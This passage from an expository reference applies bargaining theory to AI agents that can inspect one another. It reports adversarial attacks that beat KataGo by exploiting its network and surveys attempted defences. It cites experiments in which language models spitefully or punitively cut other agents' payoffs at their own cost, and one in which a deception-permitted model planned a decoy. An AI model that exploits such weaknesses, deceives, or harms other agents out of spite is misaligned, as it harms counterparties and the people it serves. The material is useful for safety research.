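Powell finds the same pattern in several causes of war. He considers two sides that divide a stream of benefits over time and can't commit to future divisions. If one side is about to become stronger, it has to concede enough beforehand to keep the other from attacking. War follows if the increase in what the rising side can secure by fighting is larger than the bargaining surplus, the part of the total that neither side can secure by fighting. In the example, repairing the flaw raises what the country can secure from 0.2 to 0.5. The surplus before the repair is 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is less than the increase of 0.3. Powell applies the condition to first strikes too. A country that negotiates when it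 could have attacked gives up its advantage and lets the other side strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

Fearon derives a very similar condition for first strikes but doubts that it has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. Fearon thinks such advantages more often narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. Software flaws could come closer to the extreme case, because a single flaw might give an attacker full control, and an update might remove the flaw overnight.

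The reader also can't easily use the flaw to bargain for a better offer, because it would have to convince the other side that it had found the flaw, and the other side would then hurry to repair it. Japan faced the same problem with its war plan.

A country that expects all this will not voluntarily open itself to inspection, however much of the savings the reader shares. It would lose 0.3 by revealing a flaw of this size, while avoiding the war would save the two sides only 0.2 combined.

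### The password game

Information about a weak point can also destroy a partnership between two sides that have no dispute. Kovařík and colleagues describe a reader that invites the readable agent into a joint business. If the agent accepts, the business succeeds and each side earns 100. The agent puts its profit in an account protected by a four-letter password. The reader can leave the account alone or try to guess the password.

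| | Reader | Readable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reader leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| Reader guesses correctly | 200 | −10 |
| Reader guesses wrongly and goes to jail | −999 | 123 |

There are 26⁴ (456,976) possible passwords, so a blind guess will almost certainly send the reader to jail. If the reader doesn't read, it leaves the account alone, the agent accepts the invitation, and both earn 100.

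Now suppose the reader can pay to learn the password once the agent has accepted, and that both sides get nothing if they don't do business. The password raises the reader's possible earnings from 100 to 200, so the reader will look if looking costs less than 100. The agent expects to end up with −10 if it accepts, so it turns down the invitation. Each side loses the 100 it would have earned, even though no theft takes place. Both would be better off if looking cost more than 100.

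Reading helped in the trust game because it exposed the side that might steal. In the password game, the side that can read is also the one that might steal, and only the other side's secret stops it.

### Arms control and the problem of inspection

Countries have long faced a version of this problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle like Fearon's. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could save money by agreeing on the balance of power that the race would have produced. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will secretly cheat, but a country could let inspectors see enough to prove that it isn't cheating. Coe and Vaynman ask why countries so rarely do this.

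Their answer is that inspectors who can check for banned weapons can often learn other things too. For example, someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no prohibited missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement has to allow enough inspection to deter cheating without leaving the inspected side vulnerable. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides won't reach an agreement.

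In their model, country B may try to arm and country A may monitor it. An attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known at once, and A detects a failed attempt with probability τ. If B is caught either way, the deal ends. When B doesn't admit inspectors, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what A and B together save by having a deal, and A can offer all of it to B as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off B would be with new weapons than under the punishment for cheating. The factor δ, which is less than 1, discounts payoffs in the next period. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain by it.

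If B admits inspectors, τ goes up and cheating becomes less attractive. But inspections can also increase what A would get from a war and reduce what B would get. If they improve A's prospects in a war enough, A will do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. This resembles the reader's decision to strike when it finds a serious flaw.

Iraq is one of their three historical cases. After the Gulf War, other countries wanted proof that Iraq had ended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had no weapons programme to hide, and that it obstructed the inspections because it expected the United States to use the information in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. If this account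 is right, Iraq was in much the same position as the strong country in the example, because it could have proved that it had ended its programmes only by revealing how to attack it.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to confirm that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the construction of large warships, which countries could verify by spying, without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. These three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over the past two centuries, but they are a small sample.

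*Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's book on the same subject, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She adds that the danger of exposure can't fully explain when countries sign and how much monitoring they accept. A country that is sure its rival would cheat won't sign anything. If political upheaval in the rival country makes the first country less sure, it may decide that an agreement with intrusive monitoring is worth the risk. Vaynman thinks doubts on both sides probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

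Other writers think the main obstacle is something else. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* accepts that verification without espionage is a real problem but argues that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that today they don't seem to be. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments have sought several things at once from arms control, including an advantage over their rivals. In reply to accounts that stress the American pursuit of superiority, Coe and Vaynman argue that even a country that wants to be ahead should prefer to get there as cheaply as possible.

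The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a criticism that is harder to answer within the model. It argues that hostile governments won't limit weapons they consider essential, and that Washington tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped complying. Coe and Vaynman assume that A withdraws B's reward once it catches B cheating. If A keeps rewarding B after catching it, better inspections won't deter B. The same applies if a reader detects a broken promise in an agent's code but keeps dealing with the agent.

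### How to tell the two kinds of information apart

We can sort a fact into one kind or the other by asking whether it would affect the result of a fight even if the reader didn't know it. A strong army wins 60% of the time whether or not the reader knows its strength. Learning that strength improves the reader's estimate and helps it make an acceptable offer. The location of a weak point helps the reader only once the reader learns it, and then it makes an attack more profitable. By this test, the lowest price the sales agent will accept is information for bargaining, although the supplier would rather keep it secret. The password and the string of characters that crashes the agent are weak-point information.

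Clifton notes that the unravelling argument applies again if a side can reveal its strength without revealing its secrets, but that limiting disclosure may be difficult. In Japan's case, the army's strength was a fact for bargaining, but the most convincing evidence for it included the plan of attack. The evidence the reader would see therefore needs sorting, as well as the fact it proves.

Some facts pass the test as bargaining information and still lead to an attack. Suppose the reader learns that a weak country's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.3 to 0.6. This would happen whether or not the reader knew about it. But an attack today is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the reader, and after the change the country will leave the reader at most 0.5. The reader is in the same position as if it had found a flaw that was about to be repaired. A rival could have the same reason to act now if an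 AI agent's code shows that a much more capable version will replace the agent next week.

Knowledge of an opponent's aims can also make war more likely. In Powell's example, Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. As it became more certain, it concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy him. Powell suggests that a state may also choose to fight because deterring an opponent year after year may cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war.

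A weak point that nobody can repair may instead lead to settlement. Once both sides know about it, it is part of their relative strength. The exposed side will have to accept a worse deal, but the inspecting side is in no hurry to attack because its advantage won't disappear.

The hardest facts to sort are those that a reader needs to make a deal but could also use to attack. Suppose a purchasing agent uses a rule to decide which invoices are genuine. An honest supplier needs to know the rule to get paid, but a dishonest one could use it to write a fake invoice that the agent will accept. If both can inspect the agent, the rule can't be revealed to the honest supplier without also helping the dishonest one. The owner could instead disclose it only to suppliers whose own programs rule out fraud, which is the kind of conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose.

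## Readers that value harm to the other side

The bargaining examples so far assumed that the reader wanted the highest payoff for itself and did not care about the other side's payoff. Some readers might also want the other side to lose. Suppose the purchasing agent has found the string that crashes the sales agent. The purchasing agent's reason for wanting a crash would determine what it does with the string and whether the supplier can buy it off.

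### Three reasons to cause harm

A selfish reader uses the string to get money, demanding a discount and threatening a crash if the supplier refuses. It gains nothing from the crash and may lose by it, because, as Clifton notes, a threatener bears the direct costs of causing harm and sometimes risks retaliation or legal action. The reader would therefore rather have the discount, although it may make another demand later.

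A punitive reader sends the string because it thinks the sales agent has wronged it, for example by lying about stock. Inspection can provoke this reader by revealing an instruction to lie in the agent's code. A reader that punishes only to deter future lies has no reason to continue once punishment stops deterring anyone, but one that values the liar's loss for its own sake will punish even when nobody will ever find out.

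A spiteful reader counts the supplier's loss as a gain even if the supplier has not provoked it, so a discount has to be large enough to compensate the reader for giving up the crash.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite more broadly, as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences under at least some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups, but not punishment meant only to deter. The arithmetic below also covers vengeful agents if we treat them as indifferent to other agents until one wrongs them, and spiteful towards that one afterwards.

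### The bargaining range with a spite weight

An agent's spite weight, s, is how much it values one unit of loss to the other side relative to one unit of gain to itself. An agent with s = 2 would give up 1 unit to make the other side lose anything more than half a unit. The extension of the bargaining model below is an illustration created for this reference.

As before, the two sides dispute something worth 1, and the reader wins a war with probability p. The costs of war are c₁ for the reader and c₂ for the target. If the reader gets a share x in a settlement, the target gets 1 − x, so the settlement is worth this much to the reader:

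x − s(1 − x)

War is worth

(p − c₁) − s(1 − p − c₂)

The reader accepts the settlement if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Collecting the terms gives (1 + s)x ≥ (1 + s)p + s·c₂ − c₁, so the reader needs

x ≥ p + (s·c₂ − c₁)/(1 + s)

The target cares only about its own payoff, so its limit is the same as in the basic model. It concedes at most p + c₂, and never more than the whole prize. As long as p + c₂ is no more than 1, the width of the bargaining range is

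(p + c₂) − p − (s·c₂ − c₁)/(1 + s) = (c₁ + c₂)/(1 + s)

A selfish reader has s = 0, so the bargaining range has its usual width, c₁ + c₂. A spite weight of 1 halves the range and a weight of 9 cuts it to a tenth, but no finite weight closes it. If the target concedes p + c₂, it is as badly off as it would be after a war. Even a very spiteful reader prefers this concession to war, because it does the same harm and leaves the reader with c₁ + c₂ more.

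### What reading changes

Let p = 0.6, c₁ = 0.1 and s = 2. If the reader can inflict 0.3 on the target in a war, it needs a share of at least 0.6 + (2 × 0.3 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.77. The target will concede up to 0.9, so the two can settle.

Now suppose the reader inspects the target and finds a weak point that lets it inflict 0.8. To settle, it now needs 0.6 + (1.6 − 0.1)/3 = 1.1. The target would give up as much as 1.4 to avoid this war, but it has only 1, so no settlement is possible. A selfish reader would still accept anything above 0.5. If it made the offer, it would take nearly everything, and there would be no war.

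| Reader's spite weight | Share it needs if it can inflict 0.3 | Share it needs if it can inflict 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.1, so no settlement |
| Most the target can concede | 0.9 | 1 |

To see why the last bargain fails, imagine that the target offers the whole prize. If the reader fights instead, it gives up 0.5 on average, made up of 0.4 from the risk of defeat and 0.1 in costs. The target goes from 0 to −0.4. With a spite weight of 2, the reader values that loss at 0.8, so it fights. In general, when c₂ is more than 1 − p, no settlement exists if

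s > (1 − p + c₁)/(c₂ − (1 − p))

If the reader could inflict a harm of 0.8, its spite weight would have to be above 1.25 to rule out a settlement. If it could inflict 5.4, more than five times the value of the prize, any weight above 0.1 would be enough. But if it could inflict no more than 0.4, the target would be no worse off after a war than after giving up everything, so no amount of spite would rule out a settlement.

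The example leaves out the target's other assets, and a target with assets worth 0.1 could reach the 1.1 that the reader needs. It also keeps the spite weight constant, although an agent might stop caring about further harm beyond some level. Finally, the model assumes that the weak point doesn't affect who wins and that a settlement prevents the reader from using it later. A spiteful reader would still want to use the weak point after being paid, and a target that expected this might refuse to pay.

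### Conflict that costs an agent nothing

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if another outcome would have been better for every agent. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches people at most kinds of work.) Fighting might not be costly in this sense for a purely spiteful agent, which acts as though it were minimising another agent's payoff. The same may be true of an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers.

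Clifton considers both cases "prima facie quite unlikely" and treats them as the extremes of a spectrum of conflict-prone preferences. Milder preferences on the spectrum, including a taste for risk, still reduce the number of outcomes that both sides prefer to fighting, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous. In the illustration, less extreme preferences can also rule out peace if the reader can do enough damage.

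The target's uncertainty about the reader is one of those other causes. Suppose the target makes the only offer in the earlier case, where the reader can inflict 0.3. A selfish reader accepts 0.5, but a spiteful reader with s = 2 needs 0.77. If the target offers 0.77, it keeps 0.23 for certain. If it offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 when the reader is selfish and averages 0.1 from a war when the reader is spiteful. The target does better with the lower offer unless it thinks the reader is more than two-thirds likely to be spiteful. So a settlement exists with either kind of reader, but the target may reasonably take a large risk of war. Under one-sided inspection, the target can't read the reader to find out which kind it faces.

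### How training could produce spite

Spite can benefit an agent if others know about it. With the payoffs used earlier for Chicken, a driver with a spite weight above 9/11, or about 0.82, would rather crash than swerve while the other driver goes straight (this reference's calculation). An opponent that knows this will swerve, and the spiteful driver gets a payoff of 1. Macé and colleagues suggest that training on many games like Chicken could select for spite as a commitment device.

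The advantage of spite disappears if nobody can see the agent's preferences. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work on the evolution of preferences in which selection doesn't favour caring about others' payoffs, whether positively or negatively, when those preferences are hidden. So under one-sided inspection, spite is more useful as a commitment for the agent being read than for the reader.

Training may also reward harm directly. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can improve its chances by lowering its rivals' scores. An action that lowers its own score by 1 point and its only rival's by 3 increases its lead by 2. An agent that maximises its lead over one rival behaves as though it had a spite weight of 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* warns of the same incentive in tournaments with prizes for rank.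 Such prizes also encourage gambling, because a small chance of first place can be worth more than a reliably good score. They may therefore encourage both spite and risk-seeking, two of the preferences on Clifton's spectrum.

An AI system could also learn spite from people. It might imitate someone who retaliates without benefiting, or wrongly infer that people endorse what they do in anger. Macé and colleagues cite experiments in which people took revenge on partners they knew they would never meet again. They also cite research showing that people base punishment more on the offence than on how the punishment will affect future behaviour.

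Finally, an agent may generalise badly from reasonable training. If every agent in training cooperates because each threatens endless punishment for a single defection, the threat is never carried out, so training never penalises agents for punishing too harshly. An agent may also find it simpler to value harm to defectors than to work out each time whether punishment would deter anyone. Language models can develop unwanted traits without any such games. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* reports on a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme which found that a model's persona can unexpectedly develop traits such as "evil".

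### Measuring spite and punishment

A test for spite has to let an agent harm another without any other benefit to itself. In the money-burning game, a player can spend its own money to destroy someone else's. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) gave people 40 pence to spend this way and told them that nobody would gain from it. But the targets had earned their money on a task, some with a language model's help, and the experimenters designed the study so that people would mainly burn earnings they thought undeserved, so its results are evidence about punishment. A test that isolates spite needs a target who has done nothing to provoke the harm.

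Psychologists also use a measure called Social Value Orientation, in which a person chooses six times between ways of dividing points with someone else. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives the formula:

angle = arctan((average for other − 50)/(average for self − 50))

An angle below −12.04° counts as competitive. For example, a person who averages 80 points for themselves and 42 for the other person has an angle of about −15°.

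Among experiments on language models, *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of spite. Eight models chose among four divisions of points between themselves and another model. They could revise their choice after learning whether they were ahead or behind, and again after seeing the other model's supposed choice. The table shows one of the games and the spite weights, calculated for this reference, at which each option would be best.

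| Option | Points for itself | Points for the other | Best if s is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 3/4 |

In this game, Llama-4-Maverick moved from moderate choices to ones that heavily penalised the other model, even when this lost it points. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which they justified on ethical grounds, while Mistral-Small-3.2 consistently cooperated. B would also suit an agent that merely dislikes being behind, so choosing it is weak evidence of spite. The prompts described the task as an evaluation and showed who was leading, so some models may have treated winning as the goal. The scores are also hard to interpret because the one labelled "self-first" rises when a model gives up its own points.

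The evidence for punitive behaviour is stronger. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents based on four language models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). Each participant observed someone divide 30 points with a third person and could then reduce the divider's earnings to zero, at a cost of between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points. Each encounter was anonymous and happened only once, so the punisher couldn't gain from deterrence. All four models punished more often than people did and gave less weight to the cost. The models' punishment rate jumped when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, whereas people's rose with the unfairness. Giving up 9 points to remove 16 implies a spite weight of at least 0.56 towards the divider, unless the model values enforcing the rule for some other reason. Much newer systems have since replaced all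 four models.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. The agents belonged to two arbitrary groups and divided points over ten rounds. In one scenario, two named members of an agent's own group then turned on it for five rounds. When the victim later divided ten points between one of these two and an uninvolved member of the other group, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the offender about 0. The stronger models still did this fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended, even if the offenders had apologised or returned the points.

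Withholding points from an offender costs the victim nothing in that choice, so we learn little from it about how much the victim would pay to cause harm. Chen also let agents spend 1 point to publicly disavow a group member caught cheating. With 14 of the OpenAI models, at least 96% of agents paid. Among the Claude models, every Haiku 4.5 agent paid, but only 12% of Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus 5.5 agents did. With GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3, the share who paid fell to 44%, 42% and 8% if the rest of the group had excused the cheater, which suggests these agents were following the group's standards more than acting on a fixed wish to see cheaters suffer.

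Some retaliation may not be punitive. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each agent picks a number, and a high number takes profit from the other agent. When the experimenters made the opponent jump to 5.625, the language model moved to 5.0. When the opponent dropped to 2.5, a move described as an apology, the model returned to 3.75. If the game is symmetrical, two selfish players would each pick 5.0 in equilibrium (this reference's calculation), so the model may have stopped cooperating without trying to hurt the opponent.

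### Are spiteful readers likely?

The experiments give more reason to expect punitive readers than spiteful ones. None of them tests whether a model that is shown another agent's weak point would exploit it unprovoked and at a loss to itself. Spite also isn't needed to explain most of the harm a reader might do, since a selfish reader already has reasons to threaten, steal and strike first.

The evidence from humans is mixed. Macé and colleagues say that a general preference for doing great harm to others is rare in humans, while a wish to punish wrongdoers is everywhere. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) found that the typical person put positive weight on a stranger's payoff, about a ninth of the weight they put on their own. But a third of the people it studied put negative weight on another person's payoff, though part of this may have another explanation. This is compatible with what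 Macé and colleagues say, because someone can prefer a stranger to have slightly less without being willing to give up much for it.

An agent that learned to harm rivals in one game might have learned something too narrow to affect how it acts elsewhere. An agent trained in many games that rewarded harm may be more likely to learn a general rule of finding out what others want and preventing it, because that could be simpler than a separate rule for each game.

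Developers could reduce the risk by judging agents on their own scores instead of their rank, removing zero-sum games where other tasks teach the same skills, and penalising spiteful behaviour in tests. They would still want agents to punish cheating sometimes, and it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent punishes to deter cheating or out of spite. Removing spite may also invite worse offers, because opponents no longer fear a damaging fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because opponents may not know an agent's preferences. That reasoning works well for a reader nobody can inspect, but if an agent is readable, its opponent may be able to learn its preferences.

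## Who can read whom among AI systems, and what experiments show

Whether an opponent can learn an agent's preferences by inspecting it depends on which parts of the agent the opponent can access. Most AI agents today combine a language model with written instructions from the owner (the prompt), a set of tools and a record of earlier messages. An opponent may have access to one of these parts without the others.

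### Patterns of access

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run as many copies as they can afford. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders can send it text and read its replies, but they usually pay for each query, and the developer can block them or replace the model. Suppose a customer's purchasing agent runs on a closed model and a supplier's sales agent runs on an open-weight one. The customer can study the sales agent's model in private, while the supplier can only query the purchasing agent's.

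The most capable models are usually closed, so the agent that is easier to inspect is often also the weaker one. Its opponent then has better access and more skill in using that access.

A company that hosts models for other firms may be able to see the most. It may hold the weights of a customer's model, and the customer's prompts and messages pass through its servers. If the host also runs its own agents, they could in principle read the customer's agent completely, while the customer sees nothing of the host's agents. A contract may forbid this, but the customer can't easily check that the host complies.

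Two agents may also run on the same model, or on models from the same family. Each can then work out what it would do in the other's position, a rough form of simulation that requires no access to the other agent. If one owner has a larger version of the model, that side may draw better conclusions.

| The reader | What it can examine | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| downloads the opponent's open-weight model | the weights, and replies to any test | the owner's prompt, tools and private facts |
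| queries the opponent's closed model | replies to as many tests as it can pay for | the weights and the owner's prompt |
| hosts the opponent's model | potentially everything on its servers | whatever the owner keeps elsewhere |
| runs on the same model | what it would do in the opponent's place | the owner's prompt and private facts |

Access to a copy of an agent's model makes it easier to learn the agent's general habits than its private instructions. In Project Deal, where AI agents traded belongings for Anthropic employees, every agent ran on a Claude model, but each had its own prompt, drawn from an interview about what its owner wanted to trade, at what price and in what style. Someone with access to Claude could have learned how readily it concedes in bargaining, but not the lowest price a particular employee would take. An agent might still reveal that price in conversation. Anthropic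 lists this among the risks of agent markets as jailbreaking, which here means getting an agent to reveal information it should keep private.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent that tests a copy of another agent learns how likely each reply is, but not which one the original will give.

### A weak player that beat a superhuman Go program

The clearest experiments on one-sided access come from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human.

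The researchers could enter any board position into KataGo's neural network and see the output, but they could not access its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access, even if the program is a commercial product. Their adversary program played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo could neither inspect the adversary nor adapt to it.

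Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched program.

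Repeating the attack on the patched version of KataGo produced a second adversary, trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary wins in a different way, by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

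KataGo is harder to beat when it looks further ahead by using more visits (roughly, the number of positions it examines before each move). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at that setting. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, although that much search takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

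The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat, but it still beat KataGo. KataGo was far stronger in general, but the adversary had access to KataGo and had trained specifically to beat it. One-sided access can therefore let a much weaker agent win, at least in a zero-sum game against a program that can't change.

### How much did the inspection matter?

Wang and colleagues compared two ways for an adversary to predict KataGo's moves. One used only KataGo's network, as though KataGo never looked ahead. The other also simulated KataGo's look-ahead, which was more accurate but multiplied the computation needed by the number of visits KataGo used. Against KataGo limited to 8 visits, the first adversary won 88% of games when it simulated look-ahead and 15% when it used the network alone. The second adversary did so well with the network alone that simulating look-ahead added nothing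 at up to 128 visits.

So a more accurate copy of the opponent helped an adversary whose trick was fragile. But the study never removed the queries while keeping everything else the same. An adversary that played as many games against KataGo but had to guess its replies might have found the same weakness more slowly.

Exploiting the weakness takes much less access than finding it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Whoever discovers the ring attack can teach it to people who have never inspected KataGo.

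The attack on KataGo also works on other programs. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, partly because it still predicted that they would move like KataGo. But human players who understood the attack used it to beat several programs, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one. Keeping a program's weights closed therefore offers less protection if the program shares weaknesses with one that anyone can run.

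### Three defences against the ring attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions taken from the attack. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 games against KataGo with just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

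In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In the second, KataGo and an adversary took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. In the third, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. The table gives the results, with a figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. The two rows for December 2023 show the same adversary at two depths of search. The other rows each have a different adversary, because the researchers trained new ones against the defended programs.

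| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
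| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against an opponent that could keep querying the program. Most of the successful attacks still involved capturing a ring, with changes that a human would hardly notice. One exploited a new weakness in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot take back what it needs because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary used 6% as much computing as KataGo's training and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

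The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had practised on. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. This adversary won 13% of games when it played without looking ahead. That suggests it relied heavily on predicting KataGo's replies during play, although not looking ahead also weakens a player for other reasons.

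Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding enough attacks to practise on took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suspect that the underlying weakness comes from self-play, because a program that practises only against itself may never face an opponent that tests its blind spots. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a commenter suggested that some of the newer attacks might work by hiding the disaster beyond the point where KataGo's network can detect it. KataGo's developer replied that two of them, including the one on the vision transformer, were still attacks on rings.

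The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. In March 2026, KataGo's training site released a strong new network that a contributor trained mostly on the project's public data with a new optimiser. A fair test would require training an adversary against that network, because the old adversaries also failed against defended versions until they had more training.

### Language models that read each other's programs

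Players can't cooperate in Go, so it can't show whether language models would use access to reach agreements. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied games where players can cooperate. They first tested whether language models could predict a program's behavior from its code. Using 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

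The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, even with comments removed and the programs' class names replaced by meaningless labels. Replacing every name in the code with a random string reduced its accuracy to 84%. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, nearly matched it, reaching almost 88% when it reasoned step by step. Smaller models did worse. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters got 75% with step-by-step reasoning and 66% on the random names. Programs that used randomness were harder for all the models to predict.

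These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The test also covers just one very simple opponent, so a model could pass it and still fail to predict how two complicated programs would interact.

In the main experiment, two copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in ten-stage matches. Before each stage, each model read the code the other had submitted in the previous stage, along with the results so far, and wrote a new program. During play, each program was also given the other program's current code to read.

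The researchers gave each model one of three goals. The first was simply to maximise its score, the second was to do so as cooperatively as possible, and the third left it free to mislead its opponent. They ran each pairing ten times in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Taking any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking one of the opponent's colour also makes the opponent lose 2.

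The cooperative models lost only a moderate number of points to the other two kinds, and permission to deceive brought no large advantage. The programs relied most on the opponent's code in the first stage and much less afterwards. In later stages, the models did more of the reading themselves, since they could study the opponent's code from the previous stage and write a new program in response. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged that only about 10% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one.

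In one Coin Game match, a model that was allowed to deceive detected that its opponent always followed the same greedy rule. It wrote a program that copied this rule, simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result. The model also planned to add a decoy function to make the program look like a simple greedy player, but the finished program had no decoy. The program used the opponent's previous code instead of its current code, so a change of strategy could have defeated it.

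Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate which kind of model would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

In a separate test, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 were each told to write a program that cooperates with similar programs. The copies could not coordinate beforehand, yet their programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of 306 cases after a round where both had cooperated. This is a less strict version of Tennenholtz's exact-copy program, and it worked even though the two files differed. Because the models were following an instruction, the test shows that they can write such programs but not whether they would choose to.

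In all of these conditions, both players had each other's code and ran on the same model, so none was one-sided. The main experiment therefore isolates the effect of different goals when access and ability are equal.

### Project Deal: a stronger model against a weaker one

Project Deal tested agents of unequal ability that could not see each other's code or prompts. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 and an agent that bought and sold for them on the company's messaging system. The agents bargained in ordinary language without consulting their owners. Anthropic ran four markets in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged real goods based on the results of one all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

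In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. When the same item sold through Opus in one mixed market and through Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A laboratory-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle sold through Opus and $38 when it was sold through Haiku.

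Anthropic also compared prices for the same item to estimate how the choice of model affected each side of a deal. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because half of all items sold for $12 or less. The raw average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus agent. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of a Haiku buyer, so some of it probably comes from differences in what the agents traded. Anthropic adds that its estimates could also be too high if Opus agents were better at choosing which deals to pursue.

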